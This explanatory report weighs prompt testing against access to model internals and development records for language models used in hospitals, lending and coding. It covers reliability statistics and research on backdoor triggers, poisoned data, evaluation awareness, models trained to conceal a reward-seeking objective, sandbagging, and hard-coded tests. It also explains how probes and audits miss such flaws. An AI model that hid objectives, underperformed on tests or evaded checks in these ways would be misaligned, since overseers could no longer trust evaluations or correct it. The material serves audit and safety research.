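# Language models in hospitals, banks and software: why testing with prompts is judged insufficient, and what is proposed instead

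## What prompt testing is and what other access to a model allows

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its developer adjusts billions of numbers in the program until it predicts a very large body of writing well, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A foundation model is a general model of this kind that other companies build products on. A hospital, bank or software firm that uses such a product is called its deployer.

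The usual safety check is prompt testing, in which someone sends the model inputs (prompts) and grades its outputs. Engineers also call this black-box testing because the tester doesn't look inside the model. It is cheap, and anyone with an account can do it. People disagree about whether it is enough where a rare error does serious harm, and about what to add if it isn't. Proposed additions include examination of the model's inner workings, records of how the developer built it, clinical trials, and postmarket monitoring, which means checking a product's performance once it is in use.

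### Three deployments

OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, a system in which hospitals keep patient records. A clinician preparing for an appointment can get a summary of the patient's notes, laboratory results and medications, with references to the chart. UCSF Health is piloting it, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Integrates ChatGPT With Epic EHRs* (2026). If one summary among thousands leaves out a drug allergy, the next prescription may injure the patient, and an omission is harder to notice than a false statement. *Risks in large language models*, guidance from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), lists the omission of critical information as a risk alongside invented facts.

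The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians in a 2026 survey used AI of any kind in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* reports that 28% use it to generate chart summaries and 17% to assist diagnosis.

A lender might have a language model read an applicant's statements and letters and write a short assessment for a loan officer. If the model marks down people whose statements show disability benefits, the lender may refuse credit unlawfully, and the applicant has little chance of finding out why. A similar tool that looks for fraud can freeze the account that receives someone's wages. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI and that foundation models made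 up 17% of the uses. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports a 2026 figure from Finastra, a supplier of banking software, that all but 1% of UK financial firms use AI. Finastra has an interest in that figure, which also doesn't show how many firms use language models in lending decisions.

The third case is the coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs commands and corrects its own work with limited supervision. The most widely used is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 39% of professional developers used Claude Code in May–July 2026, and that 90% used some agent at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains sells such tools. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use, 37% in April 2026, up from 14% a year earlier, but its sample also included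 students and academics. The serious error here is a security hole, such as a missing check on who may open a file, which the firm then ships to every customer. Much faulty output looks fine at a glance. In the 2025 survey described in ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66% of respondents complained of AI answers that were "almost right, but not quite".

### Why assurance attaches to a use

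Assurance is evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for one stated use. Evidence that is enough for one use may not be enough for another. Suppose a model drops a relevant fact from one summary in 10,000. A programmer who uses it to condense meeting notes can accept that. A hospital that produces 5,000 patient summaries a day would have a faulty one every two days on average, and would need to know which facts go missing and whether anyone notices before it could call the model safe enough.

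Performance can also change with the setting, so good results in one health service may not be repeated in another. Helsedirektoratet gives the example of Watson Oncology, an older system that advised on cancer treatment. It did considerably worse in Denmark than earlier reports had suggested, and Danish clinicians pointed to differences between Danish and American treatment guidelines as one likely cause.

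In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from evaluating one component and treating the result as a verdict on the whole. Besides the model, a product includes instructions, filters, database connections and people who act on the output. Any of these can change in a week, so they want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. They also propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor must take on the company's word, and consider the upper two not yet feasible.

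### What is inside a model

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed while the model is in use. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, alter it, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns a particular input into an output. When a clinical assistant processes the words "allergic to penicillin", each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers for each piece of text, and the next layer uses those lists as its input. A different patient's note produces different activations, though the model's weights stay the same.

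A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. A researcher might collect activations from a thousand notes that mention an allergy and a thousand that don't, and look for a formula that tells them apart. In the simplest case, the probe computes $w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is the list of activations, and classifies the note as mentioning an allergy when the result is above zero. Training finds $w$ and $b$. If the probe works on new notes, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

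Steering tests whether a direction in the model's activations affects its output. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activations $a$ with $a + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction thought to represent "allergy" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If the model then starts warning against penicillin for a patient with no allergy, that is evidence that the direction affects its warnings. Subtracting the direction should remove the warning for a patient who does have the allergy.

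A chain of thought is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. It is ordinary output, and it often helps show what went wrong. But it doesn't necessarily reflect what caused the answer, so it can't replace examining the activations.

### The kinds of access

The argument that auditors need more than prompts, in its present form, comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), a paper by 21 researchers from universities and AI safety organisations. They took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software security and added "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to development records. They then sorted known evaluation methods by the access each requires. The table gives one check for each kind of access.

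| Kind of access | What the evaluator gets | A check it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Query only (black-box) | Inputs and outputs | Trying new or deliberately hostile prompts on the actual system |
| Partial (grey-box) | Some internal figures, such as the probability of each possible next word | Searching for a harmful prompt by following those probabilities |
| Full access to internals (white-box) | Weights, activations, and the ability to fine-tune | Probing for a concept in the activations |
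| Development records (outside-the-box) | Training data, code, documents, earlier test results | Searching the training data for biased or poisoned examples |

Even partial access helps testers. Suppose a tester wants to know whether some wording could make the clinical assistant recommend a tenfold dose. Failed attempts look much alike if the tester sees only the outputs. A tester who can also see probabilities may find that a small change of wording raised the probability of the wrong dose from 0.1% to 0.4%, keep that change, and try another.

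Full access speeds the search up further, because the tester can calculate gradients. A gradient shows how much the outcome would shift if each number in the calculation changed slightly. With images, a program can follow the gradient to an input that makes the model fail. Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two words, but testers can still use gradients to choose which substitutions to try. They can also leave the text alone and disturb the activations. Casper and colleagues think some failures are easier to find this way, though a disturbance that makes the model fail may not match any text that someone could type.

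Their example of a probe concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor worries that a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen. With the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell the two groups of users apart. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't retaining the information and so can hardly act on it. This is stronger evidence than more conversations would provide, although a better classifier might have succeeded. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor learns only that the activations contain information about the user's politics, and would need something like steering to find out whether the answers depend on it. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

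Casper and colleagues treat access to development records as separate from access to the model, because an auditor can have full access to the internals without being able to evaluate the training data, or have the data without being able to query the model. Records are especially useful when the cause of a fault lies in the data. For example, someone can plant poisoned examples in the training data to create a trigger, an input feature rare in tests that switches the model to different behaviour. A tester with only prompts has to find the trigger by luck or guesswork, whereas an auditor with the data can at least look for the poisoned examples.

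### The case for judging by outputs

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a working auditor of algorithms, rejects the paper's complaints against query-only audits one by one. An audit, on this view, should establish whether a system harms people. Finding out why is a job for the engineers who repair it, and an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased; mathbabe replies that the reasoning doesn't matter so long as the system passes consistently, on a good battery of tests. Nor do auditors have to invent their inputs. They can take the historical data and see how the system treated actual people.

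This reply is strongest for systems with a long record of decisions. If a bank has scored applicants for years, a regulator can compare the outcomes for different groups without knowing anything about activations. The reply is weaker for a clinical assistant in its first month, which has no history to examine, or a coding agent whose next task may resemble none of the earlier ones. The argument also depends heavily on the word "consistently", because past tests are evidence about future cases only as far as the two are alike.

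*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate position, treating query access as the minimum for an informative audit. A query gets a response from the system in use, whereas a document may describe a different one. The paper says the results are guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice. That is too strong if the model can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, because it may then behave better in the test than afterwards.

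### Two meanings of "internal testing"

Companies often report that a product has passed "internal testing". This usually means in-house testing, which a company does on its own product by any method. It can also mean testing a model's internals, such as its weights and activations, which engineers also call white-box testing. Casper and colleagues use "internal" in both senses, referring to a model's "internal representations" and a developer's "internal evaluations".

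A developer's internal testing does not necessarily examine the model's internals, as OpenAI's healthcare product shows. MarketScale's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Healthcare is getting wired into Epic* (2026) cites a review that OpenAI published, in which 99.1% of 4,363 ratings by clinicians were "safe" and about 39 were something other than "safe". This was prompt testing because the clinicians graded outputs, and the result contains no information about activations, though a hospital could fairly call it internal testing by the developer. An outside auditor can also be given access to a model's internals, but in January 2024 Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading model that had gone beyond queries and a limited set of documents.

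### What a deployer can do

Most deployers rent access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The deployer's software sends text there and receives text back. Some services add partial access or a fine-tuning option, but the deployer can't normally fit a probe or steer the model, and it sees only the development records that the developer chooses to show. In the Bank of England's survey, a third of AI uses came from third parties. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, and Linklaters' *AI in financial services survey results shine light on third party risks* links firms' understanding to their reliance on outside providers.

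*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one exception, a European university hospital that runs Qwen3-235B, a model with published weights, on its own premises and inside its Epic system. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it. A hospital in this position could examine the model's activations if it had staff who knew how, but it still wouldn't have the development records. Helsedirektoratet gives the example of Mistral 7B, which anyone may use without restriction. Information was missing for 45 of the 100 items on an index of what a developer might disclose, including the sources of the training data.

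Yuksel also found that users sent in less feedback once the assistant had become routine, and concluded that hospitals need automated monitoring as well. A renter can do this by logging the model's output and checking samples against the charts. It can also run prompt tests that the developer can't, using its own note templates, medication lists and the kinds of patients it sees. MarketScale recommends such local validation to any hospital that connects ChatGPT to its records. These tests are much closer to the intended use than a general benchmark is, but a test of a few hundred summaries will probably miss an error that occurs once in 10,000.

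## How many test prompts a safety claim would need

If a hospital sends a clinical assistant 10,000 test prompts and clinicians find nothing wrong with any of the answers, the assistant may still have a fault too rare to have turned up. Basic probability gives an upper limit on how often it could plausibly fail.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant fails on a prompt, and suppose that the tests are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The assistant passes one test with probability $1-p$ and all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject any value of $p$ that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the solution of

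$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

For the hospital, $3/10{,}000$ is 300 failures in a million consultations. At 5,000 summaries a day, that rate would produce one or two faulty summaries daily. The true rate may be far lower, but a clean run of this length can't distinguish 300 in a million from 3 in a million. To claim a rate below one in a million, the hospital needs to run about 3 million prompts without a failure. If one prompt fails, the hospital needs about 4.7 million in total.

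The strength of a safety claim depends on how many tests cover the cases of concern. If a bank tests its loan assistant on 10,000 applications and 1% of them show disability benefits, it has only 100 tests of how the assistant treats such applicants. Even if all 100 assessments are fair, up to 3% of these applicants could still get an unfair one. Similarly, if a software firm finds no security holes in 1,000 test tasks, up to 0.3% of tasks could still produce one. For a coding agent that does 200 tasks a day, that would be about three holes in a working week.

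### What the rule takes for granted

The arithmetic holds only if the tests contain each kind of input about as often as real use does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They added that nobody knew how to use a reliability figure from one environment to predict the figure in another. For example, a hospital that tests a model only on cardiology notes learns little about how reliable the model would be in its maternity ward.

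It is also easy to write prompts that aren't independent. If a tester makes 10,000 prompts from 100 notes by changing the patients' names, those prompts may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, and the bound is then closer to 3% than 0.03%.

The rule also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader notices only half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$. To catch an omission, someone has to compare the summary with the chart. At five minutes each, 3 million comparisons would take 250,000 hours, or roughly 140 working years. A second language model could grade much faster, but any failures it missed would raise the bound in the same way.

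Finally, the count applies to only one version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures gives confidence that it hasn't. If a product's model or instructions change every month, the tester has one month to collect the 3 million prompts for each version.

Littlewood and Strigini themselves prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what the tester believes beforehand and updates it with the results. For a tester who knows nothing beforehand, the probability of getting through another $t$ uses without failure, after $t_0$ clean ones, is

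$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 10,000 clean prompts, the chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean is one half, and the chance that the next million will all be clean is about 1%.

Earlier experience can improve these odds, but not by much. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe in the million hours almost from the start. They are also sceptical of appeals to a good development process. If a developer's last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, their formula gives the next one only an $11/12$ probability of meeting its target. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

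### The precedent in safety-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli did the same calculation for an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

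Repairing faults as they turn up and projecting the improvement forward doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment and found that one program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. Finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

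Using a second model to check the first would not spare a hospital this testing, because it would need about as many tests to find out how often both fail together. Butler and Finelli examined the idea of such a check for conventional software and rejected it. If each model overlooks one allergy in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook the same one only once in a million. But in the best-known experiment Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. For example, both models could miss an allergy that appears only in a badly scanned letter.

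Butler and Finelli concluded that modelling a system's internal structure leads back to the same impractical amount of testing. Their argument was about redundant programs and doesn't apply directly to a language model's activations. But anyone who proposes testing a model's internals to avoid that amount of testing has to show that a feasible number of tests can check the results.

Hospitals have one advantage over aircraft makers, which is that their software receives inputs less often. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has hundreds of thousands of chances to fail on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, which engineers could test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.32 years of testing to meet the same target. A clinical assistant is closer to this second case, and a developer can run many copies of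 it at once, so generating 3 million answers is feasible.

The difficulty then lies in the prompts and the grading. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and observed that cheap computing had made far longer test runs possible, and that doubt had shifted to whether engineers could trust the test set-up and the method of judging outputs. They also wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, and that some readers had wrongly taken the earlier paper to set a fixed numerical limit.

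Another option is to require less reliability from the software itself. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that do not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants get the remaining reliability from separate safety mechanisms. A hospital might similarly have its prescribing system check every prescription against the allergy list, whatever the summary contains. If this check catches 99 of every 100 omissions, the assistant itself only has to fail less than once in 10,000 prompts, and showing this takes 30,000 test prompts without a failure. But the check has to catch 99% of the cases the assistant gets wrong, and in those cases the allergy list may be incomplete too.

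Littlewood and Strigini also suggest openly setting a lower requirement for a system's first years of use, as a political decision about acceptable risk. The FDA's 2026 proposal for generative AI in medical devices would similarly allow some uncertainty before sale.

### When the failure has a trigger

Random testing is especially weak against triggers. Suppose that one request in 100,000 carries a feature, perhaps an unusual note template, that makes the assistant leave out allergies. The probability that 10,000 random tests all miss it is

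$$(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

The tester would need about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger once.

If the template is as rare in use as it is in tests, it causes at most ten failures in a million, well within the bound set by 10,000 tests without a failure. A trigger is dangerous when it is rare in tests but common somewhere people use the product. A clinic that never replaced its old template might send it in one request out of 50. Then 2% of that clinic's summaries would omit the allergies, and 10,000 tests on other hospitals' notes would probably have missed the problem.

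A tester who suspects the template can test notes written in it directly. If the assistant handles 3,000 of them correctly, the rule of three puts its failure rate on such notes below 0.1%. This is still prompt testing, but it takes far fewer prompts than the hundreds of thousands needed when they are chosen at random. It doesn't help with triggers that nobody has thought of.

### A theorem about the worst case

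In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) states the problem as a set of theorems comparing a safe model with one that has a hidden trigger. The trigger appears in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and at least a share $\delta$ of inputs in use. The two models give identical outputs unless the trigger is present, in which case their outputs always differ and the average harm per input, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by $L$.

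A passive tester draws $m$ test inputs at random and then estimates the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the expected error of any estimate is no smaller than

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is the probability of missing the trigger, which was 0.90 above. For the clinic with the old template, $\delta$ is 0.02, and if every omission counts as full harm, $L$ is 1. The error is then at least 0.45 percentage points. A tester who has seen no trigger has the same data whether the true harm is zero or 2%, so has to give the same estimate in both cases. The best estimate is about 1%, which is wrong by about one percentage point either way. The formula's lower bound is roughly half of this because the proof isn't as tight as it could be.

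An adaptive tester chooses each prompt based on earlier answers, as people do when they try to break a model. Srivastava defeats this tester by scattering the triggers with a hash function, which assigns every input an apparently random number between 0 and 1. Inputs with numbers below $\varepsilon$ are triggers. An odd answer therefore doesn't help the tester choose the next prompt, and the probability that $m$ prompts include a trigger is at most $m\varepsilon$. The error is at least $\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$.

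With the same figures, this is about two in a million, far less than the passive tester's error. Scattered triggers are on average as rare in use as in tests, so they can do only limited harm. The result also depends entirely on the triggers being scattered. If similar prompts tend to fail in similar ways, a tester who gets one strange answer can try similar prompts.

Srivastava's cryptographic result describes triggers that testers have practically no chance of finding, even though every input in use contains one. It relies on a trapdoor one-way function $f$, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, $x$ and $\pi$, and the model misbehaves when $f(\pi) = x$. Someone with the key can work out the right $\pi$ for any $x$, but a tester without it can only guess. If each part is $n$ bits long, a guess succeeds with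 probability $2^{-n}$.

The result assumes that such functions exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved, and that the tester has limited computing power. It also assumes that the tester can't calculate $f$ even in the easy direction. Srivastava acknowledges that the result fails without this assumption, because the tester could pick any $\pi$, compute $f(\pi)$ and have a working trigger. Someone who extracted $f$ from the model's weights could do the same, though finding it among billions of numbers might be very hard. The construction describes deliberate sabotage by someone who also controls the inputs in use, so an unusual mix of patients wouldn't produce it by accident.

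A worst-case theorem shows that some possible model would defeat every tester of a given kind, but not that such models are common. Srivastava says that the results don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. It is a strong assumption that outputs are perfectly identical without the trigger. An assistant that loses allergies in one template may well garble other parts of the same note, or make smaller mistakes with similar templates, and a tester could notice. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car was tested with little snow, and testers could add more without examining the software's internals. The theorems do refute the claim that any model that passes a set of prompt tests must be safe, but experiments are needed to show how well prompt tests work on ordinary models.

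### How much a probe would help

Srivastava also argues that a tester with access to the model's internals can avoid these limits by using a probe to detect the hidden trigger. The probe's quality, $\gamma$, is the share of trigger inputs it flags plus the share of ordinary inputs it passes, minus 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds has a quality of 0.8. To estimate the average harm with an error of at most $\varepsilon_R$, except with probability $\eta$, Srivastava's theorem asks for

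$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$ and both $\varepsilon_R$ and $\eta$ at 0.05, the fraction is 11,250 and the logarithm is about 5.48, so the tester needs about 61,700 inputs from actual use and the same number of test inputs.

This is weak support for probing. An error of five percentage points is far too large for a hospital that cares about one failure in a million, and by the same formula, estimating harm to within one in a million would take about 150 trillion inputs. The theorem also assumes that the tester has inputs from actual use, which the passive tester lacked. A hospital that could grade a random sample of its real summaries would need only about 740 to estimate the average harm within five points at the same confidence, without any probe. A probe might still save work where grading is expensive, since it can run on every summary.

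The proof also contains an error in how it corrects the harm estimates for the probe's mistakes. Suppose that 20% of inputs contain the trigger, both in tests and in use, and that the trigger always causes full harm and nothing else causes any. The true average harm is then 20%, but with a probe that is right 90% of the time, the estimate from Srivastava's formulas converges to about 11% as the tester collects more inputs. A correct formula exists, but the figure of 61,700 doesn't follow from the proof as written.

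Even a corrected theorem would need a probe of known quality. To learn that a probe flags 90% of trigger inputs, a tester needs a collection of trigger inputs, and someone looking for an unknown trigger has none. Researchers who plant a flaw in a model can measure the rate because they know where the flaw is.

### Estimating rare outputs with the weights

Access to the weights gives a clearer advantage when a prompt only rarely produces a bad output. A language model usually chooses each next word partly at random, so the same note can produce a good summary 9,999 times and a dangerous one once. A test that samples one answer per prompt will nearly always miss the dangerous summary.

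In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most probable word at every step. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

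Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They use steering to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, draw answers from this less safe version, and then correct for having done so. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the steered model gives answer $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that the original does, each harmful answer counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure. The estimate from $k$ answers is

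$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the steered model gives it once in ten. Among 500 answers from the steered model, about 50 are harmful. Each counts as one thousandth of a failure, because the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give it. The total is therefore 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, there is about a 95% chance that none would be harmful. The calculation requires the probability of the whole answer under both models, and steering requires access to the model's weights.

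The steered model must stay close enough to the original, or a few answers with very large weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' probabilities and can switch back to the original after the first few words. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for invented facts and sycophancy in smaller tests on two models, with 20 leading questions for each.

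The agreement is less certain when harmful answers are very rare. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers will include one harmful answer on average, but more than a third of such samples will include none. Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful answers in the sample out of the comparison, and they note that their estimates from ordinary sampling are unreliable at such low rates.

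Angell and colleagues also used the method to see how much wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 0.19 with the most harmful rephrasing. One prompt is therefore a poor guide to a whole topic, even when the tester knows its failure rate precisely. Using the estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests, they could predict fairly accurately how likely the rest were to include one above a given level of risk. But those requests came from the same collection, so this is little evidence that the predictions would be accurate for a hospital whose notes look different.

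Angell and colleagues list further limits. The language model that judges which answers are harmful makes mistakes. The experiments used fixed sets of prompts and models that don't write out a chain of thought first. They also tested only single exchanges, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds of steps. The method can show that a given note leads to a dangerous summary once in 10,000 attempts, but someone still has to choose the note, so an unknown trigger could be missed. Most deployers rent access to the model, so they would have to ask the developer to run the method.

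## Experiments in which auditors searched for a planted flaw

Access to a model's internals would be most valuable if it revealed flaws that nobody had thought to test for. This is hard to check on ordinary models, because nobody has a complete list of their flaws. Researchers therefore train a model to behave badly in a particular way, give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and compare the auditors' answer with the planted flaw. They call such a model a "model organism", after the laboratory animals that biologists study.

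### A hidden objective and four teams

Several later exercises build on one that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue high scores from its reward model, the program that grades its answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Reward models grade imperfectly. If one favoured long summaries, for example, a language model with this objective would pad its summaries whether or not that helped the doctor reading them.

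*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The techniques included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting the features these produce.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations in a form people can read. A probe needs examples of the property it looks for, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't, which makes it attractive to an auditor with no particular suspicion. It approximates each list of activations $a$ as

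$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ and the directions $d_i$ stay fixed after training and $f_i$ measures how active direction $i$ is on this piece of text. There may be tens of thousands of directions, or features. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any one word. Someone then collects the passages on which a feature is most active, and a language model writes a label for it, such as "drug allergies". The auditor runs the suspect model on ordinary prompts and reads the labels of the most active features. These labels are guesses, and an active feature, like a successful probe, shows only that the information is present.

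Three of the four audits succeeded, which shows that outsiders can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. It's unclear how much examining the model's internals contributed, because sparse autoencoders were only one of several techniques. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs only prompts, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The exercise included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often the same auditors would have wrongly reported a flaw in one.

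### False alarms in the search for deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that included both harmless and sandbagging models. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it can, which would undermine any safety claim based on that test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one task. A second team of three or four people had to work out which two. They had 160 person-hours to use prompts, transcripts and probes, and then another 80 in which they could also train the models further. For comparison, they had a small model they knew to be harmless.

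The table gives the second team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Estimate before further training | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed the sandbagging in Cedar, which they considered the only model fit to deploy, and raised false alarms about all three harmless models. Their correct verdict on Oak was shaky, because they gave a 92% probability that it was sandbagging on a reasoning test where it was doing its best, and 75% on the computer-security test where it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated their estimates because the rules required them to give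 each sandbagging model at least 90% to win.

Most of these verdicts came from prompt tests. The team tried many instructions on each model, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a harmless one. But harmless models often improved just as much, sometimes after instructions unrelated to the task, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Reading transcripts also misled the team. Yew was a copy of the harmless comparison model, padded with layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model of its apparent size, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

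The team also trained probes on activations from each model while it played an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tasks, more consistently than any other model's. The team would have done somewhat better if they had trusted the probes. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as Baobab's overuse of double negatives, and the team had no way to subtract that effect. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too small a sample of ordinary conversations. The probes didn't work at all on Oak, which the team discovered when they told it to underperform as a check and its scores didn't rise.

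Further training gave the best results. The team trained a model on a single correct answer to one test question, then measured how much its score on the whole test improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so the team changed its mind about that model. The team was now right about two of the five models, with two false alarms and one miss. It ran out of time to try the method on Oak's computer-security test, where Taylor and colleagues later found that it raised the score by about 35 percentage points. However, the method can also improve a harmless model such as Baobab, which gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions and which the team still suspected.

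After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models. Some of the most active features had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have raised suspicion. But in the unaltered model that both were made from, the most active feature on the tests had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues were divided over whether the technique would have helped.

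This exercise involved only one team and too few models to give reliable detection rates. In an earlier trial with simpler models, auditors using prompt tests and transcripts caught one of two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on correct answers to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This would be of little use to a hospital that rents a model it cannot fine-tune.

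### Comparing tools on 56 models

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They altered Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to make 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws. The flaws included agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations, and writing code that passes its tests only because the expected answers are written into it. Each flaw had four versions, which combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the flaw. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

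With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools used only prompts:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format, reached 58.0%.
- Having the model write the user's next message reached 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, reached 51.6%.

In each case, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the auditor. When the auditor had to write its own, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

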